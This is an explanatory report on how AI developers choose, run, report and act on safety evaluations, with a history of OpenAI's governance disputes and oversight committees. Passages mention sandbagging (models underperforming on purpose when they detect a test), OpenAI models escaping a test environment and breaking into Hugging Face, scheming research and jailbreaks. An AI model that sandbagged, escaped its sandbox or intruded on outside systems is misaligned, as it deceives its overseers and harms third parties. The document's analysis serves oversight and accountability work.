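# Do AI companies keep running, publishing and acting on safety tests that go against them?

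## How an unfavourable safety test result can be lost

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), test them for danger before release. These tests, called safety evaluations, check whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, whether it behaves harmfully, or whether its safeguards can make it safe. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, restricting who may use it, or protecting its files from theft. Most of the large developers have promised to run such tests, report the results and hold back a model that fails.

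These promises are easy to keep while the results are good. An unfavourable result damages the developer's reputation or gives it a reason to delay, restrict or cancel a model, and the people who see the result first usually work for the company that stands to lose from it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Evaluation integrity is the degree to which a developer chooses, runs, interprets, reports and acts on its tests regardless of whether the results suit it. It can fail without anyone lying, through a series of small decisions that are each easy to defend.

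The simplest evaluation is a list of prompts. Testers ask a model for harmful instructions or abusive content and record whether it refuses, offers something safer or complies. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. Many tests are automated. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines these as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often with another language model as the grader. Tests of dangerous skills have the model plan laboratory work or attack a practice network.

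A developer's response to the scores depends on its frontier safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such documents. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires added safeguards or a halt. Before launch, the developer holds an internal release review to decide whether the results permit the release. At or near launch, it publishes a report on the tests and safeguards, called a system card or, at some companies, a model card.

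### Six decisions between a score and a release

A hypothetical AI model can break into company networks by itself. Its developer has forty simulated break-ins for testing models, and its safety framework requires extra safeguards before anyone outside the company may use a model that completes twenty or more. This model would complete thirty if tested in its final form with every aid that a competent attacker would give it. Six decisions determine whether the launch changes as a result.

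The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out that evaluators have limited money, people and time and must set priorities. Staged break-ins take weeks to build and need staff to supervise them, while a multiple-choice quiz on network security takes an afternoon, so there are often ordinary practical reasons to leave a test out. But omitting a test is also the least noticeable way to lose an unfavourable result. If last year's model completed eighteen break-ins, a team that expects the new one to complete more than twenty can drop the exercises, run the quiz instead and report the quiz score accurately. Readers of the system card won't notice, because nothing in it shows that a test was left out.

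An unfavourable result can also be lost when the developer tests an earlier version of the model than the one it releases. A model keeps changing until launch, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A score describes only the checkpoint that was tested. In the invented case, a checkpoint from six weeks before launch completes fourteen break-ins, and the developer reports the fourteen even though later training adds the missing skill. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, records in *Scheming research* that it assessed a "near-final checkpoint, representative of GPT-5.3-Codex", OpenAI's coding model of February 2026. That checkpoint may well be close enough to the released model, but only someone with both versions can check, so outsiders depend on the developer's word.

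Testing only the finished model also misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Its example is an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The trouble arose far too early in development for any test of the final model to have caught it. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, which are outside organisations whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal models and records.

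Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. They can use better prompts, more attempts, software tools and extra training to draw out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. With one attempt per exercise and no tools, the invented model completes seventeen break-ins and falls short of the threshold. The count is accurate, but the result is a false negative, meaning that the test failed to detect a dangerous capability. Kumari gives a real example of how a little more effort can change the result. In a paper of November 2026, Anthropic described a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, so a test that scores single answers passes the model, while Anthropic's method fails it if any reply in the whole conversation is inappropriate.

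Drawing out a model's full capabilities in a test takes a lot of resources. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. OpenAI trained a version for misuse to estimate the worst that a malicious user could get out of it. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had refused the others. OpenAI has also let some testers read a model's written-out reasoning to catch sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it detects a test. A score published alone leaves out all of this information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ranks what a developer might disclose, from assertions about its internal test runs up to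 full reports with methods, thresholds and results, and notes that fuller records would help outsiders spot wrong methods and misleading results.

Even if the score of thirty gets through all these steps, the developer must still compare it with the threshold, and it can decide that twenty out of forty was never the right measure because the practice networks had no human defenders. That may be true. xAI's reason for setting aside a threshold is harder to excuse. The newsletter modelrepublic reports, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that xAI's rules barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. But according to the newsletter, the danger of losing control is arguably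 greater in models that act on their own, as coding models do.

A company can also find that its own model has met a threshold. OpenAI warned that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack skill under its framework, then ran more evaluations. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it declared the threshold met, which obliged it to add safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in the same weeks, which invites suspicion. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and a company that wanted only to dodge its rules would be unlikely to volunteer for that.

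An unfavourable result can be lost in more ways at the reporting stage than at any other, and delay is the most respectable of them. According to the campaign group PauseAI, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 but published nothing about its safety tests that day. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". A report published weeks after launch may be complete and honest but still come too late for anyone to use it to oppose the launch. Developers also control what the reports contain. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it publishes mutually agreed excerpts from outside testers' reports and has "the final say" over what goes into its system cards. This control allows selective reporting, which means publishing the results that suit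 the publisher and omitting the others. The honest alternative can be simply to acknowledge a gap. Apollo, for example, states in its public list that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

Finally, a company can accept an unfavourable result and still not act on it. In the invented case, the release review hears the number thirty and agrees that the model has crossed the threshold, but launches on schedule because a senior manager judges that monitoring will catch the attackers. The manager may be right. After several companies promised to halt dangerous development, ITPro quoted researchers who considered evaluation "meaningless" unless someone has the power to block a release. That goes too far, since a published bad result can still warn users and embarrass a company into caution, but it is close to the truth for a result that stays inside the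 company.

### Results before and after safeguards

The invented developer can also choose the version and the report at once, by testing the model with its refusal training switched on. The model then declines most of the break-ins and completes three. "Three out of forty" is accurate, but it reflects the effect of the safeguard, whereas thirty reflects what the model can do without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, lists reporting only results with safeguards applied as a form of selective disclosure, because it makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak, a way around the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment as two stages, one assessing capabilities and the other assessing the measures that contain them.

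In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues used four models to show why a reader needs to know both how capable a model is without safeguards and how often it complies with dangerous requests. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions on hazardous chemistry that are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on the original questions, with 70–75% correct, against 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models complied with fewer than 15%.

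Knowledge scores alone would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o, though o1 refused and GPT-4o often helped. Compliance scores alone would have grouped o1 with Claude and Gemini and hidden how much depends on o1 continuing to refuse, which matters if a thief or a customer with retraining rights can remove its refusals. The exercise therefore shows that the two measurements can group the same models differently. It does not establish how dangerous GPT-4o was, because Bowen and colleagues call it a proof of concept and admit that their cut-offs (60% for knowledge, 20% for compliance) were arbitrary.

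Few developers had published test results from both before and after safeguards were applied. By the same count, OpenAI did so for o1; Anthropic reported only results before safeguards, from "low-refusal" versions of its models that it did not clearly define; Google's card for Gemini 1.5 gave only results after safeguards; and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI has since said that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity examined GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards.

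### What picking results does to the reader

This example shows how much a true but selective report can mislead. Suppose a company has four tests for one danger. Each test detects a dangerous model 60% of the time, the tests err independently, and none flags a safe model as dangerous. A dangerous model then has a 40% chance of passing any one test and a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of passing all four. If the company runs only two tests, the chance of passing both is 16% (0.4²).

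Now suppose the company runs all four tests and publishes whichever two it likes. It can show two clean results whenever the model passes at least two tests. A dangerous model passes none with probability 0.6⁴ (13.0%) and exactly one with probability 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ (34.6%). The company can therefore publish two clean results, without falsifying either, for the remaining 52% of dangerous models.

Suppose that one model in five is dangerous and that safe models always test clean. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees clean published results should then put the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8), where *m* is the chance that a dangerous model would have produced the same report.

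| What the company publishes | Chance that a dangerous model yields this report | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four clean results from four tests | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Two clean results from two tests | 16% | 3.8% |
| Two clean results picked from four tests | 52% | 11.6% |

The last two reports look identical, so a reader who mistakes the selected pair for the only pair will estimate the danger at 3.8% when it is 11.6%.

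Real tests are less independent than this. Tests that share a weak elicitation method or an outdated checkpoint tend to miss the same dangerous models. If all four tests always agreed, the company would gain nothing by picking which results to publish, but two clean results would also be weaker evidence than they seem. A dangerous model would pass both 40% of the time, and the reader's probability that the model is dangerous would fall only to 9.1%. Real tests also raise false alarms, which gives a company honest grounds to doubt a single bad result. Neither complication helps a reader who does not know how many tests the company ran. Medicine addresses this problem with preregistration, in which researchers record before a trial what they will test, how they will judge it and that they will publish the result.

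### Good and bad reasons to stop a test

Developers cannot run every test forever. Some tests become saturated, meaning that every new model scores near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. If every model completes all forty break-ins in a test of dangerous skill, the exercises can no longer rank the models, but the results still show that all of them can break into networks of that kind. A developer can fairly retire the exercises, but it should not then describe the danger as unproven.

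Other tests turn out to be flawed. Kumari lists several faults from Anthropic's paper: test questions that have leaked into the training data, answers left exposed in the test environment, questions so predictable that a model can learn a shortcut, and automated graders that pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. In a test of good behaviour, leaked questions and lenient graders make the model look better than it is, so fixing them should usually make the result worse. In a test of dangerous skill, a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is, so the developer has good reason to discount the score. If a developer looks for faults only after bad scores, it will end up with a biased set of tests, even though the faults it finds are real.

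A test can also be unsafe to run, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Anthropic recommends restricted environments and live monitoring for cybersecurity tests. A developer that lacks these safeguards should stop testing until it has them, but once the environment is secure, the danger is no longer a reason not to run the test.

The illegitimate reasons for dropping or changing a test are that the score would trigger a threshold, upset a launch date or read badly in the press. Companies will seldom admit to these, so outsiders have to judge by the circumstances. They can check whether the developer announced the change or just left the test out of the next system card, whether it explained the reason before it knew the result, and whether it introduced a replacement that covers the same danger. A replacement is far more convincing if the developer runs the old and new tests on one model and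 publishes both scores, because readers can then see whether the new test is easier. xAI does poorly on these criteria. According to the newsletter, it used the exemption for coding models to justify a release that had already exceeded the limit.

OpenAI's rules for outside assessors include a weak version of advance explanation. They call for a scope agreed beforehand and a record of the safety claims under examination, according to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules also give OpenAI time to fix what the assessors find before the assessors publish. Agreeing the scope and allowing time for fixes are both sensible. An agreed scope makes it harder to drop a test quietly, but it also lets the company exclude an awkward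 question from the start.

### Pressures on the result, and the promises that should hold it

Commercial deadlines affect the early decisions most. A fixed launch date limits how many tests can be run, which checkpoint is ready in time and how many weeks remain for elicitation, even if nobody is hoping for a good score. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a culture that, in the attorney general's words, "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet ruled on this allegation.

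Fundraising puts pressure on what a company reports. Investors value a company on models it hasn't sold yet, so a bad result can lose it money before it delays anything. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays an Axios report that employees feared their leaders would put profits before safety. On the day the report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price in early trading, though one morning's trading doesn't prove that the report caused the fall. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

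Boards matter most when a company is deciding whether to release a model. Directors appoint the chief executive and can stop a launch, but they also have to keep the company solvent and its investors patient, so they may suppress an unfavourable finding or keep it from being ignored. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that will examine some of OpenAI's tests, will send its complete findings, including material that the public will not see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

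How well a promise holds under these pressures depends on who can change it and who can enforce it. A public pledge is the easiest kind of promise to make and to abandon. At the White House in 2023, companies pledged to publish reports that "should include the safety evaluations conducted". In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access for embedded evaluators. Two months later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

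A framework is more exact, but the company that wrote it can amend it. METR notes that companies may update these policies as their understanding of the risks grows, which is reasonable but also convenient for the companies. In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

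The terms of a contract between a company and an outside tester may protect either party. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require outside testers to get its written approval before they publish work on unreleased models, but OpenAI also states that no payment depends on the result. A statute, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), is the only form of commitment that the company cannot rewrite. But if a statute holds a company to its own framework, the company still decides what to write in that framework.

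Neither OpenAI's contract excerpts nor Transluce's published terms include a promise never to drop a test because its results are bad. The closest wording comes from the four-month pilot that Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the data could be unfavourable. These terms limit what OpenAI may keep from Apollo or remove from Apollo's reports, but they do not stop OpenAI from retiring one of its own tests after a bad score.

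## OpenAI's board and its power over releases, 2022–2025

By 2022, two boards could, at least in principle, stop OpenAI from releasing a model. One was the board of directors of the nonprofit that OpenAI's founders set up in 2015, which controlled the for-profit company that built and sold the products. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and they had to judge whether he was telling them the truth about the models. The other was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up together to review individual models before release.

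Most of what outsiders know about the two boards comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its rival xAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Former directors and executives testified under oath. Several had fired Altman or fallen out with him, and Musk's lawyers called them because their testimony helped his case. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The trial therefore did not settle whose account was right.

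### The Deployment Safety Board and three disputed episodes

Microsoft had a conflict of interest on the DSB, because it stood to profit from the releases that the safety panel reviewed. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* summarises a filing by Musk's lawyers, which claims that Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. By the same account, the 2023 deal gave Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2% until the investors had received their returns. In written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, Altman described OpenAI as "an entirely independent company governed by the OpenAI Nonprofit" and pointed out that Microsoft had no board seat. He was referring to the board of directors, not the DSB, in which Microsoft had a share.

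The DSB's reviews were also fairly rough. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that the former director Helen Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Skipping such a review may not have lost much information. The argument for requiring it anyway was that a company that skipped weak reviews of mild models would find it easier to skip more rigorous reviews of dangerous ones.

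The earliest of the disputed episodes was Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India in 2022. Microsoft tested the model on users of its search engine, Bing, without their knowledge, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation relayed by Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, gave a similar account in court, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She added that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

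Microsoft was criticised for running the test, and Altman for keeping it from the directors. The complaint against Altman was the one that contributed to his dismissal. Musk's lawyers asked Tasha McCauley, another former director, whether his failure to disclose the test was one of the incidents behind the decision, and she answered "Yes". If The New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI played a small part in the test. But the episode suggests that the DSB could withhold its approval but could not stop a partner that already had the model. The directors could hardly deal with that weakness if nobody told them about it.

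McCauley agreed that Altman was fired partly because he had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The evidence is thin, since the lawyer described the incident and McCauley gave only a one-line answer. It does not establish how many of the three enhancements had actually been reviewed.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, produced the most direct testimony. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Big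 Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Three senior people made this allegation, including McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, but they were not independent witnesses. McCauley testified that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". The screenshots were in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for them, in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Jason" refers to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter.

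OpenAI's lawyer then asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he did not know. She asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was secondhand. He had not changed his mind about Altman, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

So the testimony supports the claim that Altman told Murati something she believed to be false. Whether it was false depends on what Kwon had told Altman, and whether the model skipped its review is a separate question. Musk's side treated both as facts. Piedmont Exedra reports that his lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, whom Musk's team was paying $1,500 an hour,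 said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His point about boards is sound, but his testimony cannot help prove facts he was asked to assume. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him.

In all three episodes, the complaint in the testimony is that the directors could not reliably find out whether a test had taken place. The testimony does not describe anyone hiding a dangerous result. The uncertainty was arguably worse for a board that met only occasionally, because directors can challenge a bad result once they have it, but not a missing review that they believe took place.

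### The dismissal of November 2023

The directors also disagreed with Altman over who should sit on the board. During 2023 they considered adding an AI safety specialist, and the candidates included the researchers Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background", which contributed to a deadlock. In April 2023 Altman suggested that Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner believed this was an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively.

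Altman had some grounds for complaint too. D'Angelo's company sold Poe, a product that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said on a podcast that Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board (quoted in Fortune, 2024). But Sutskever, who later voted with her, testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had at one point supported removing her.

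Sutskever wrote his memo because one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He sent it as a disappearing email to the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He left Altman out because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". By then, the directors were learning about the company's safety reviews from screenshots passed along in secret. Toner said the board had also learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch on Twitter, according to Silicon UK.

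In November 2023 these four directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, saying publicly only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". But the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares to investors, and a collapse of the company would have put that money at risk. Microsoft was in discussions to hire Altman and most of his team, which gave the staff somewhere else to go. In a text exchange with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, worked out that buying out the employees' equity would cost $29 billion, or $25 billion without Sutskever's stake.

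More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Hayden Field of The Verge reports that Murati's signature was first on the list, although she had supplied the evidence against Altman. She testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Campbell's evidence, carried by Sarkari Forms, helps to explain how people could distrust him and still want him back. She had understood at the time that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. The letter showed that staff wanted the company to survive, but not whether they believed Altman had told the truth about safety reviews.

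The executives made the same argument to the directors, warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity may have to close a company that endangers humanity. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think OpenAI was anywhere near them. He withdrew his support for the dismissal because he also thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and he denied having worried about his shares.

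The board had used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but Altman was back in less than a week. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Sutskever blames the directors' inexperience for a rushed process, and a board that had interviewed Kwon and published its reasons might well have kept more of the staff's support. But better preparation would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's interest in hiring the team. Any later board that considers dismissing a chief executive over safety will know that the employees and the main investor may be able to reverse its decision.

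### The law-firm review

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to that summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

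This appears to contradict McCauley, since three of the six incidents she confirmed under oath concern the DSB, but the two accounts can be reconciled. The directors fired Altman because, in Toner's words, they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", not because they thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. OpenAI could accurately call that a loss of trust. But much of what the directors felt unable to believe was about whether safety reviews had taken place, which a reader would not have guessed from the summary.

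McCauley also doubted whether Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, could make decisions impartially where Altman was concerned. She recalled that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director and that Taylor himself had mentioned their many connections. This is a good reason to want the full report, and without it outsiders cannot check what the investigators concluded about the three episodes. It does not show that the investigation was biased, since a law firm carried it out and it did not clear Altman of everything.

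### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gave its board power over releases instead of going back to relying on the directors' power to dismiss the chief executive. Its first frontier safety framework, in December 2023, gave the board a veto over risky AI, and Lokmat Times reports that the company also promised regular drills "to stress-test against the pressures of our business and our own culture". In 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. He left the committee that year, and it became an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

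The change made the board's power easier to use. In 2023, a director who doubted a model could do little about it short of firing the chief executive, whereas a committee can delay one model for a month without provoking a staff revolt or an intervention by Microsoft. In principle this is a much better tool, but in 2024 it existed only because OpenAI's board had voted for it, and the board could have reversed that vote.

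In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised itself to raise capital more easily. Its original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, have legal duties to protect charitable assets, and they pushed OpenAI to change the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and owns about a quarter of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions and would not oppose the plan in court.

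The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state agreed not to object. The committee stays with the foundation rather than moving to the business. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This matters because thresholds can miss risks and because OpenAI writes its own. If the company loosens its framework to let a model through, the committee can still halt the release.

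On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Directors of an ordinary company would have to consider investors' losses before giving up a profitable launch over a doubtful safety result. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring but counted this rule and the committee's power to halt deployments as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

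The rule is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. A director who believes that humanity gains most when OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals can vote for a risky launch in good faith, without considering shareholders. The rule also applies only when the directors recognise a question as one of safety, and a choice between one week of testing and three can easily reach them as a scheduling question.

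The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI goes further in some places. It requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and OpenAI must send the attorney general a copy. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation must also notify the state before any material change to the committee's authority, so that authority can't be changed quietly, as developers' frameworks can. The memorandum does not give the state a veto over such changes.

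Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. The board surely tried to do this when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed, which supports his conclusion. The strongest reply is that the new conditions give two state governments a reason and a right to intervene, whereas nobody outside OpenAI used such a right on the directors' behalf in 2023.

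### What the committee sees and who chooses it

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Under both agreements, he may attend every meeting of the business's board as an observer, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get on safety and security. This would have helped in 2023, because Altman could not have given the directors and their safety chair different accounts of a review. But Kolter is entitled only to information that reaches the directors. If a team drops a test, or a manager decides that a worrying score does not need the board's attention, he will not learn of it through these rights.

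A less prominent clause in the California memorandum may prove more useful. It requires the business to give the foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to its research, models and employees. If the two cannot agree on what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this clause, through the foundation, to question the people who ran a test, instead of relying on second-hand accounts as Sutskever did in 2023. It would still have to know what to ask, and its four part-time members cannot read every evaluation of every model. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff". Transluce has promised to send its complete findings to the foundation's safety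 committee, which would give the committee some evidence unfiltered by OpenAI's managers.

The foundation's board chooses the committee from its own members. Both states named Kolter as the first chair, but neither took part in choosing his successor or the other members, and neither required the foundation to appoint anyone from outside. Kolter may not sit on the board of the business, but the other three committee members may. The conditions require only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, counting Kolter, serve on the foundation's board alone. A majority of the committee could therefore also sit on the board of the business whose releases they review.

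California dealt with this overlap by requiring directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to the mission, given by outside lawyers and the business's own compliance officer. That is a mild remedy for a conflict of interest. The overlap does have one advantage, because a director of the business hears about a planned launch while there is still time to delay it.

There is no public record of the committee using its power. A week after the two agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Independent, that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The agreements use a stronger word, allowing the committee to "require" such measures, though Kolter may simply have been cautious or polite. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because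 its proceedings are confidential.

Neither agreement requires the committee to publish its decisions, or even to count them. Secrecy is defensible because members can speak more freely in private, and a report on why they stopped a model could reveal to attackers what it can do. But it also makes the committee's influence hard to judge. If it has never used its veto, that may be because managers fix models they expect it to reject, or because it approves whatever it receives, and outsiders could not tell which. The business must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. He could ask how often the committee has rejected a model, but nothing in the memorandum requires anyone to tell the public the answer. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company's head of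 safety systems explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee.

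## OpenAI's shorter tests and revised rules, 2024–2025

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first major model that OpenAI tested under the safety framework it had published the previous December. Over the following year, staff and outside testers complained that OpenAI left too little time for the tests, and in April 2025 the company rewrote the framework.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers rated a model's risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. Testers also had to train versions of the model for particular kinds of misuse, to find the worst it could do. An internal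 panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the ratings and advised the chief executive or his delegate, who made the decision. The board could overrule that decision.

OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4o had to fit a May launch date that the company's leaders had set. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. The tests for catastrophic risks took one week, despite complaints from employees. Before the tests began, OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. One of the three people complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

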